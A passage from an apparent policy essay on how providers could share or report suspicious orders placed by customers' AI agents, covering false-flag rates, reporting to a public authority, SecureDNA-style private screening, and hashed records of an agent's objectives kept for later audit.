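1 − 0.989²⁰⁰ ≈ 89%

of at least one false flag. If every flag went to every provider, most large customers would soon look suspicious. It would be fairer to share a case only after a trained reviewer had examined it and the customer had had a chance to explain.

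Providers could report suspicious requests to a public authority instead of a competitor. Brockmann and colleagues describe meetings between governments and companies as a way for authorities to learn of suspicious inquiries. The authority could notice when reports from several providers concerned the same customer, without telling any provider about another's business. It would see only what the providers had thought worth reporting, so this works better for refused requests than for a series of orders that each looked normal.

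Cryptography may reduce the conflict. SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders, already compares sequences with a database of hazards without exposing the database. Providers might compare sample or customer records in a similar way, although matching whole experiments would be harder because two laboratories can describe the same work differently.

A customer could also keep its agent's objective and reasons private but send the provider a hash of them with each order. The provider would learn nothing about the research from the hash, as long as the hashed file included random text to prevent guessing. If a serious question arose later, the customer could give the original file to an investigator, who could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten the reasons after the experiment.
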